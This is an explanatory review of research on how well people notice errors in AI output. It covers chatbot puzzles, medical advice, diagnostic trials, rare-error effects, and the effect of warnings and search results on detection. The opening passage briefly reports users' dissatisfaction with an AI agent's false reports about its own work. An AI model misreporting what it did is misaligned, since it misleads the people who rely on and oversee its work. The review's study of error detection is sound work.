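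Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. Leaving out the first objection in each case lowers the 40.3% to 30.7%. Yang and colleagues caution that broken software can annoy users too, and the comparison can't separate that from annoyance at the false report.

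## How often do people notice wrong answers and advice?

People who ask a chatbot a question usually can't check the answer by running it, as programmers can with code. In experiments with a secretly faulty chatbot, people who consulted it accepted about three-quarters of its wrong answers. Doctors who had already reached the right answer gave it up about a third of the time when an AI system contradicted them. Members of the public who were asked directly whether medical advice was accurate rejected 58% of the wrong advice. These figures aren't directly comparable, partly because people can accept an answer they suspect is wrong.

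### A chatbot that was secretly wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants each tried to solve seven puzzles from a test where each question has a tempting wrong answer. A puzzle of this type might say that a notebook and a pen cost $11 together and that the notebook costs $10 more than the pen, then ask for the price of the pen. Many people answer $1, but the right answer is 50 cents. If the pen cost $1, the notebook would cost $10, only $9 more.

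Most participants could consult a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, and briefly explain each one. Participants could question, ignore or overrule the chatbot.

The table shows how many puzzles participants got right in the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, and in the third, with 450 people online.

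| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The last two columns include puzzles for which participants had a chatbot but didn't consult it. In the first experiment, participants with a chatbot didn't consult it for nearly half of the puzzles. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, and those who received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

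Shaw and Nave then pooled all three experiments and looked only at puzzles where participants had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Participants accepted the wrong answer 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

#### Time, money and trust

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

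Participants followed wrong advice no more often under a time limit (72.3%) than without one (74.6%), although Shaw and Nave conclude that time pressure made people more likely to accept a wrong answer than to correct it. In the pooled data, successful corrections fell to 6.2% under time pressure, while failed attempts to overrule the chatbot rose to 13.8%. The limit may have done harm mainly by leaving people too little time to work out a better answer.

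In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overruled 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also rejected fewer right answers, 7.8% versus 12.4%. Their sensitivity (*d′* in signal detection theory) was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the other group, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

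The same participants got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped. Participants also learned from the feedback that the chatbot made mistakes, which ordinary users may not find out. Even with the money and feedback, participants did much worse on puzzles with wrong advice (45.5%) than on puzzles without a chatbot (64.2%).

The odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than correcting it were about 4.4 times as high for participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI. The odds were 63% lower for those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test, and 54% lower for the same difference in enjoyment of effortful thinking. People who reason well are also more likely to solve such puzzles unaided, so they weren't necessarily more suspicious of the chatbot.

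### Does accepting a wrong answer mean missing the error?

The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people are already tempted to give to these puzzles. In the first experiment, participants without a chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, so many of the people who accepted the chatbot's wrong answers would probably have made a mistake without it.

A rough calculation shows how many. Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. Suppose that they got 45.8% right on the remaining puzzles, the same as people without a chatbot. The second experiment supports this assumption, because people who rarely or never used the chatbot did about as well as people without one. If *x* is their accuracy after consulting it, then

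0.528 × *x* + 0.472 × 45.8% = 31.5%,

which gives an *x* of about 19%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy from about 46% to 19%, or 27 percentage points. Participants accepted about 80% of the wrong answers, so in roughly a third of those cases the chatbot cost them a puzzle they would have solved. In the other two-thirds, they would probably have been wrong without it. They still failed to correct the error, but the chatbot didn't make their answer worse.

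The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, so people might notice a smaller share of errors in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. But Shaw and Nave used only errors that many people find tempting, and some mistakes in ordinary answers are easier to see.

Some participants may have suspected an error and entered the chatbot's answer anyway to finish sooner. The improvement in the third experiment fits this explanation, but people may also have checked more carefully when they had money to gain. Participants in that experiment rated their confidence after each puzzle and were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right, which suggests that most people who accepted a wrong answer believed it.

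### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can check the answer to a puzzle by doing the arithmetic, but they often can't check a fact on the spot. The best response may then be to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit this.

In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film or the vehicle a character drives. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the AI model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

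The table shows how often they did. In the conditions with money at stake, participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Experiment | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
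| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of the payment | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: recorded AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment, even when participants hadn't asked for its advice. In Experiment 2, it also raised average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, from 29.6 to 75.9 with no money at stake and from 37.7 to 73.5 with money at stake. Participants with the AI had little reason for this confidence. With no money at stake, they got only 9.2% of the questions right, while participants without it got 27.5% right.

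Financial incentives helped a little. With money at stake, participants who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often, and accuracy with the AI rose by between five and seven percentage points in each experiment. Even so, participants with the AI declined to answer far less often than those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no significant evidence that it did.

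These experiments measure how people handle uncertainty more than how well they spot errors. Somebody who has never seen a film can't recognise a wrong answer about it and can only decide whether to trust the source. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who followed the AI can't have been sensibly relying on a good tool, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and somebody who has found AI systems reliable on other subjects might reasonably trust one here. The experiments did not test whether people would be as reluctant to say "I don't know" if the advice were usually right.

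The fall in accuracy is better evidence of missed errors, since it suggests that some participants gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. Lenient marking may explain part of the fall, though. For the question about the vehicle, "a car" counted as correct, so a participant who made that vague guess would have done better than one who copied the AI's more specific but wrong "Fiat 500".

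### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors can compare medical advice with what they already know, so they should be better able to notice errors. Most trials measure how accurate doctors' diagnoses are when the advice is wrong, and few include a question about whether the doctors noticed any errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that studied *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation too readily. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations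 for three of the six cases. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received advice without errors chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors who received advice with errors. On a broader score that also covered their reasoning and next steps, the groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%.

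The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If those doctors did as well on these cases as the first group did, they correctly diagnosed about 62% of the cases with faulty advice, although some of them hadn't consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap between the groups came from errors misleading doctors and how much from the lack of good advice.

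#### Errors that the AI made by itself

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used errors that an AI system had made on its own. They gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer with passages from the guidelines and textbooks it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and made a final choice.

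With the AI's help, overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Judging from the published counts, the AI was wrong in about one decision in eight, which is closer to ordinary use than an error rate of one in two.

In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them (64.6%). By the rough calculation for Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who could have solved a puzzle alone got it right about 40% of the time after wrong advice. The doctors may have done better because they had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. They also had to inspect every source, which busy doctors may not do in a clinic.

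The citations seem to have made a large difference. When doctors judged that none of the cited passages supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%). When they judged that at least one passage supported it, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 (34.8%).

Chanda and colleagues warn that a source about the right disease or drug can make an answer look verified without establishing it. But they did not assign good and bad citations at random. Doctors who were unsure of their own answer may have found both the AI's answer and its sources more convincing. The numbers are also small, so the 34.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

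#### Experience and the type of task

The doctors most likely to follow wrong advice are often the least experienced. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

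| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists rated mammograms wrongly more than half the time when the AI's suggested rating was wrong. But rating a mammogram involves judgement, and a radiologist who moves towards the AI's rating has not necessarily missed an obvious mistake. The suggestions were also simulated ratings of images, not written advice from a chatbot.

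A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than more expert colleagues do.

Other trials found less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed lung samples with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 2.3%. Only 12 of those 120, or 10%, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists didn't necessarily notice the AI's error in the other 108, because in some of those cases they may have made the same mistake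 without the AI.

In a randomised trial of Google's medical AI system AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. Many of these were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists overseeing the system usually identify its fabrications, and that the combination produces fewer errors overall. The 6.5% figure includes only the fabrications they reported, so it doesn't measure how many they missed.

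Doctors can also doubt advice without reaching a better answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that when an AI gave doctors a biased answer about a rare blood disease, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse. The doctors tended to rate those AI answers as neutral or negative, so many probably noticed that something was wrong. The estimates are very imprecise, and an unchanged answer may mean that the doctor ignored the AI.

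### How the public judges medical advice

Many patients consult a chatbot because they have no doctor to ask. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge whether 15 chatbot answers about common health problems were accurate. Ten were accurate and five were not. This design measures error detection more directly than the clinical trials do.

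| Wrong advice about | Judged inaccurate | Undecided | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% |
| Rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |

Across all five answers, participants judged 58% of the wrong advice inaccurate and 23% accurate, and were undecided about the rest. They also judged 14% of the accurate advice inaccurate, with rates for single answers ranging from 3.5% to 29.6%. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they were less likely to reject wrong advice about chest pain, which can be an emergency, than about heartburn.

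Many people have had heartburn or looked after a feverish child, which may be why they recognised those errors more often. If so, people could be less likely to notice errors on subjects that few of them have experience of, including many questions about tax or inheritance law. But there was only one wrong answer for each health problem, so the differences may come from the particular answers rather than the subjects.

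The 58% is also uncertain because Denecke and Gabarron themselves decided which answers were accurate, without having a clinician check them. Everyone saw the answers in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the later judgements. A survey that asks about accuracy fifteen times also probably makes people more alert to errors than they would be at home with a sick child.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They had an older AI model answer 150 real questions that doctors had already answered on an online health platform. Four doctors judged 44% of the AI answers to be of low accuracy. Across three experiments, 300 members of the public read a selection of the doctors' and the AI's answers.

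On average, participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they were likely to follow potentially harmful advice or seek unnecessary medical care. In one experiment, they correctly identified whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer about half the time, no better than chance.

These ratings don't give a detection rate either. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the four doctors had marked only "maybe" accurate, so some may have contained no clear error. The doctors' answers are also a weak standard of comparison. They were often terse or hard to follow, and participants found them slightly harder to understand than the AI's. Someone who gives both answers the same rating may be marking down the doctor's writing rather than missing the AI's mistakes.

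Advice can be harder to judge than an answer that is simply right or wrong. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested how well chatbots help people make medical decisions, such as whether to go to an emergency room. The chatbots helped no more than an ordinary internet search. Participants didn't always ask the right questions, and the replies often mixed good recommendations with poor ones, which made it hard to know what to do.

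## How does detection change with difficulty and expertise?

People are less likely to notice an error when it is subtle, and probably also when errors are rare. Knowing the subject helps them recognise an error they look at closely, but there is much less evidence that it makes them look closely.

### Three kinds of difficulty

A piece of AI work can be difficult because the task is hard to do, the result is hard to check, or the error in it is hard to see. These difficulties often occur together, but they don't have to.

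Multiplying 4,817 by 3,962 by hand takes several minutes, but anyone with a calculator can check the answer in seconds. The correct answer is 19,084,954. An answer of 1,908,495 is obviously too small, because 4,800 times 4,000 is about 19 million. An answer of 19,084,854 looks as plausible as the correct one, but the error is just as easy to find with a calculator.

Summarising a 200-page report takes a long time but isn't hard. Checking the summary takes nearly as long, because the checker has to read the report. A reader who follows the company may notice at once if the summary reports a loss as a profit, but nothing in the summary looks wrong if it leaves out an exception on page 140.

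A legal argument is hard to write and hard to check, because the checker has to find the cited cases, understand them and know whether later courts have overruled them. Some errors are still easy to see. For example, a client with no legal training will notice an argument that supports the other side.

Harder tasks tend to produce more failures, users skip more checks when checking takes longer, and subtler errors are more likely to get past a check. Studies that compare easy tasks with hard ones usually change more than one of these kinds of difficulty at once, so they can't show which one made people miss more.

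### Subtle errors and hard questions

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) varied little except the size of the error. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had told them to verify the scores and not copy them, but had not told them that some scores were deliberately wrong by at least two points.

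On a five-point scale, the experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, the largest error possible. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the sound scores.

These experts had an unusual advantage because they had already scored the same videos and could compare scores. But teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, so an expert may have accepted a score they doubted. There were only 26 valid planted errors, so the detection rate for each error size is imprecise.

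People seem to be worse at detecting hallucinations when questions are harder. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) cites a test by Zhou and colleagues in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall, but 44.2% in complex clinical cases. Complex cases are harder both to solve and to check, and either could explain the drop.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Its suggestions raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level on the questions it got right, but made no meaningful difference on those it got wrong, where people adopted its answer more often than not. Questions that are hard for a model may also be hard for people, so human review may be least effective where the model is most likely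 to be wrong.

Long and dense answers may add to the problem. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three academic evaluators assess chatbot answers in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers. This is weak evidence, because there were only three evaluators and the questions and the scoring form both changed between rounds.

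### What readers infer from an answer

A reader who can't check an answer has to guess from the text whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these guesses with the model's confidence, which is based on the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Users normally see only the text.

In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

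Participants also overestimated how accurate the answers were, especially on multiple-choice questions. In a second experiment with 179 people, longer explanations raised confidence further but did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, and newer models may express doubt differently. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so doubtful answers were more common than in ordinary use. Participants were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions, so the results measure how well people judge an answer by reading it. People who look things up may do much better.

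Users who doubt an answer also don't necessarily replace it with a better one. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

### Errors that raise no suspicion

Some users check an answer only when something seems wrong. That habit fails if a missed error causes no suspicion, and brain recordings suggest this may be common.

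Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded the brain activity of 27 people with scalp electrodes. Participants looked at an image for six seconds, then read a sentence from an AI-written description of it, one word at a time, and judged whether the sentence matched the image. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error, such as the wrong number of objects. Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They did slightly better on errors about how objects were related (91%) than on those about attributes such as number or state (86%), but the difference was not significant.

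When participants caught an error, the wrong word produced a stronger response than correct words. The difference began about a tenth of a second after the word appeared and continued through stages that psychologists associate with attention, meaning and re-evaluation. When participants missed an error, their response to the wrong word did not differ significantly from their response to correct words. Software trained on the recordings could distinguish caught errors from correct words, but it performed close to chance on missed errors.

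People who missed an error may therefore have had no passing doubt to act on. But judging from the published rates, each participant missed only about seven errors, too few to rule out small effects. The stronger response may also be part of noticing an error rather than a cause of it.

Participants had just seen the image, so they had the information they needed to catch the error. Someone reading about an unfamiliar subject has no prior knowledge to check the text against.

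### Errors in one's own subject

Students seem to catch AI errors mostly in subjects they know. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 final-year computer engineering students to describe hallucinations they had observed and how they identified them. Most of the subjects the students named were in their own field, such as programming, mathematics and electrical engineering. About a quarter of the comments about subjects concerned general information or unfamiliar topics.

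Just over half of the students' comments about identifying hallucinations described judging an answer by reading it, for example noticing that it was illogical or too general. The rest described checking the answer in some way, and nearly a third of those involved questioning the same AI again.

Shoufan and Esmaeil think the students noticed more errors in technical subjects because they had the knowledge to recognise them. The survey can't establish this, because students can't report errors they missed. Suppose a student notices ten errors in programming and two in history. If the AI made twenty errors in each subject, the student noticed half of the programming errors and a tenth of the history errors. But if the AI made only two errors in history, the student noticed both. Engineering students probably also ask more questions about engineering, and they can run code to see whether it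 works, which could also explain the difference.

Interviews also show where people feel able to judge accuracy, which may differ from where they judge it well. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT. Most said they could judge its accuracy when they knew the subject, while others relied on outside checks.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

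Better AI systems make fewer errors, which could make the remaining ones harder to catch, because people tend to miss targets more often when they are rare. Psychologists who study visual search call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

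*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high.

Other causes probably contribute. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) links many misses to lapses of attention. Some misses are hasty responses, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that these were easy to reduce in an experiment that let people correct their last response.

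People are also more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A user who has learned to look for fabricated citations might overlook an unusual kind of AI error, even if errors in general are common.

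#### Does the effect apply to AI errors?

The closest tests with AI errors also use images. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched pictures for target letters while a simulated AI model drew boxes around possible targets. As the model became more accurate, participants did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. Similarly, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment with another kind of automated system, in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task manually.

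No published experiment appears to have varied how often a chatbot's written answers are wrong and measured what share of the errors readers notice. There are reasons to expect error frequency to affect detection less than target frequency does in visual search. Caruso and colleagues found that the visual search effect was larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and chatbot users seldom get such feedback. *Transparent systems, opaque results* also concludes that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants.

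But most visual-search experiments leave out a choice that AI users have, which is not to check at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a sensible user would spend checking. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with one that gets through takes 600. Catching an error then saves 590 minutes. Each extra minute of checking has roughly a one in five chance of finding an error that is still there, so it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a remaining error is above

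5 / 590 = 0.85%.

In this model, if 10% of outputs are wrong, the best check takes about 12 minutes and finds 92% of the errors. If 2% are wrong, it takes about four minutes and finds 58%. Either way, 0.85% of outputs still contain an error after the check. A product that fails less often therefore saves checking time, but it doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its failure rate drops below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worth the time.

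Real users have to guess the failure rate. Lijo tested the effect of a wrong estimate, using an AI model to review business briefs that each contained nine figures. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. People might react less strongly to a wrong estimate.

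*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which employers must pay more to keep supervisors vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate.

### Fewer unnoticed errors, but a larger share

A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. The invented figures below compare two versions of a product. The failure rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the detection rate falls from 60% to 30%.

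| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 20 |
| Failures that users notice | 60 | 6 |
| Failures that users miss | 40 | 14 |
| Missed failures as a share of outputs | 4% | 1.4% |
| Missed failures as a share of failures | 40% | 70% |

The new version is clearly better, because only 14 failures go unnoticed instead of 40. Even if users noticed none, they would miss only 20. But users would overestimate the improvement, because the errors they notice become ten times rarer while the errors they miss become only about three times rarer. Someone who judged the new version by the errors they had noticed would think 0.6% of its outputs were wrong, when the true figure is 2%.

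The improvement also depends on people using the product only as much as before. If the new version is so good that they use it three times as often, they will miss 42 failures in the time it used to take them to miss 40.

### How much does expertise protect?

The best argument that expertise protects people is that, without looking anything up, readers notice errors when a claim conflicts with something they know, and experts know more. This would help explain why senior radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than junior ones, and perhaps why papers by less established authors contained more fabricated references. It also suggests that experts will miss errors that don't conflict with anything they know. A historian may notice a railway journey in 1750 but not a wrong page number in a citation, because historians don't memorise page numbers.

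Direct comparisons of experts and novices are scarce outside coding and medicine. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% were not reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who rated it lower. But the participants were members of the public, and probably few were experts, so the result is stronger evidence about self-assessed knowledge than about expertise.

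One reply to the argument is that people use AI most where they know least. Shoufan and Esmaeil describe a "verification paradox", in which hard tasks give people more reason to use AI but leave them less able to verify its answers. Suppose a lawyer notices 70% of errors about law and 20% of errors about other subjects. If four-fifths of the errors she receives concern other subjects, she notices only 30% overall:

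0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%.

The reply is plausible, but its strength depends on what people use AI for. Many professionals use it mainly for work they know well, as programmers do when they ask an agent to fix their own code. Their overall rate would be much closer to the rate in their own field.

Another reply is that experts have the knowledge to catch errors but often not the time. Peer reviewers blame lack of time for unchecked citations, and a time limit made people worse at correcting a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles. Fluent text also gives an expert in a hurry few reasons to slow down. Experts may therefore do better in an unhurried test than at work, though this doesn't show that they are as easily misled as novices.

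Expertise also seems to do little to reduce the effects of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how much the rarity of targets changed their decisions. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians who screen for breast cancer missed cancers when 1% of cases had cancer, although clinicians found those same cancers when half of cases did. The clinicians knew what the cancers looked like and believed that the rare ones belonged to real patients, so the misses probably weren't due to ignorance or low stakes.

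## What helps people notice more errors?

General warnings that an AI can be wrong have small or inconsistent effects. Showing search results next to an answer seems to help more, because it gives people something to compare the answer with. AI software can find most of the false claims in an agent's report if it has a record of what the agent did, but researchers have not yet tested whether users act on its findings.

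### Warnings

In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, about half of the participants saw a notice with every answer warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The table shows how often participants rated a false answer as somewhat or completely inaccurate.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Small fabrications | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Gross fabrications | 48.4% | 57.4% |

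The warning didn't seem to make participants doubt genuine answers more, since they rated those about 4 out of 5 for accuracy on average with or without it. But participants who saw the warning still failed to reject more than half of the false answers, including absurd ones such as an answer that changed a colour from white to neon green. The warning also had no significant effect on how often people liked or shared false answers.

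Participants typically finished in about 16 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people keep paying attention to a warning they see every day.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, for example, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

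Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested warnings and corrections in two experiments with 1,223 participants in total, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Warning people in advance lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article on their reasoning. Correcting the misinformation did reduce its influence, but someone must notice an error before they can correct it.

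Some aids reduce reliance on wrong answers only by making people more suspicious of everything. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic and estimation problems. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting of words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some conditions, but generally did not make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad. Some participants even became more confident after making a poor choice.

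#### Warnings about specific weaknesses

Describing where an AI tends to fail may help people more. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues also review, such descriptions helped people detect errors on three kinds of task.

Researchers at Boston University tested specific warnings on two kinds of task, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. They warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then asked them to use it for related work. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify ChatGPT's output on that task. The maths warning had no significant effect, and few students verified the maths.

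Both warnings named a weakness, so being specific was not enough. Some students said they already trusted AI with maths, and some said the time limit kept them from checking more often. The study measured whether students checked, not how many errors they found.

Longer lessons don't necessarily work better. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school seniors a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not reduce their reliance on them.

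### Search results beside the answer

Search results give people independent information as well as a reason to doubt. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate nine AI answers each, of which three were genuine, three contained small fabrications and three contained gross ones.

One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to run a search themselves, starting from a ready-made query they could change, and upload a screenshot of the results. The table shows the average accuracy ratings on a five-point scale.

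| | Genuine answers | Small fabrications | Gross fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search results lowered the ratings of false answers by about the same amount, and neither lowered the ratings of genuine ones. People who searched for themselves also rated genuine answers higher than the other groups did. Confirming an answer themselves may have convinced them more than seeing the AI system supply its own evidence.

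The gap between the average ratings of genuine and false answers shows how well people told them apart, though these averages are not detection rates. For small fabrications, the gap was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with fixed results, and 0.74 when participants ran their own searches. In the 2024 experiment, the warning widened the same gap by only about 0.18 points. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used answers from different AI models.

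Even after searching, people gave small fabrications an average rating above 3, the midpoint of the scale, even though about nine in ten searches produced a correct answer. A search on an obscure subject might find nothing useful or repeat the error. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made some misinformation seem more believable.

The experiment also left people little choice about whether to check, so it shows that search results make a check more likely to succeed, but not that people would look at them in ordinary use. Pew found that people rarely click on the sources in AI summaries, which suggests that most would not.

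Companies may also hesitate to show evidence that exposes their products' mistakes. Participants rated the AI model about 3.3 out of 5 overall when they had search results and 3.55 when they had none.

#### Sources and explanations

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish sources, which make an answer easier to check, from explanations, which may only make it seem complete. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did noticeable inconsistencies in the explanations.

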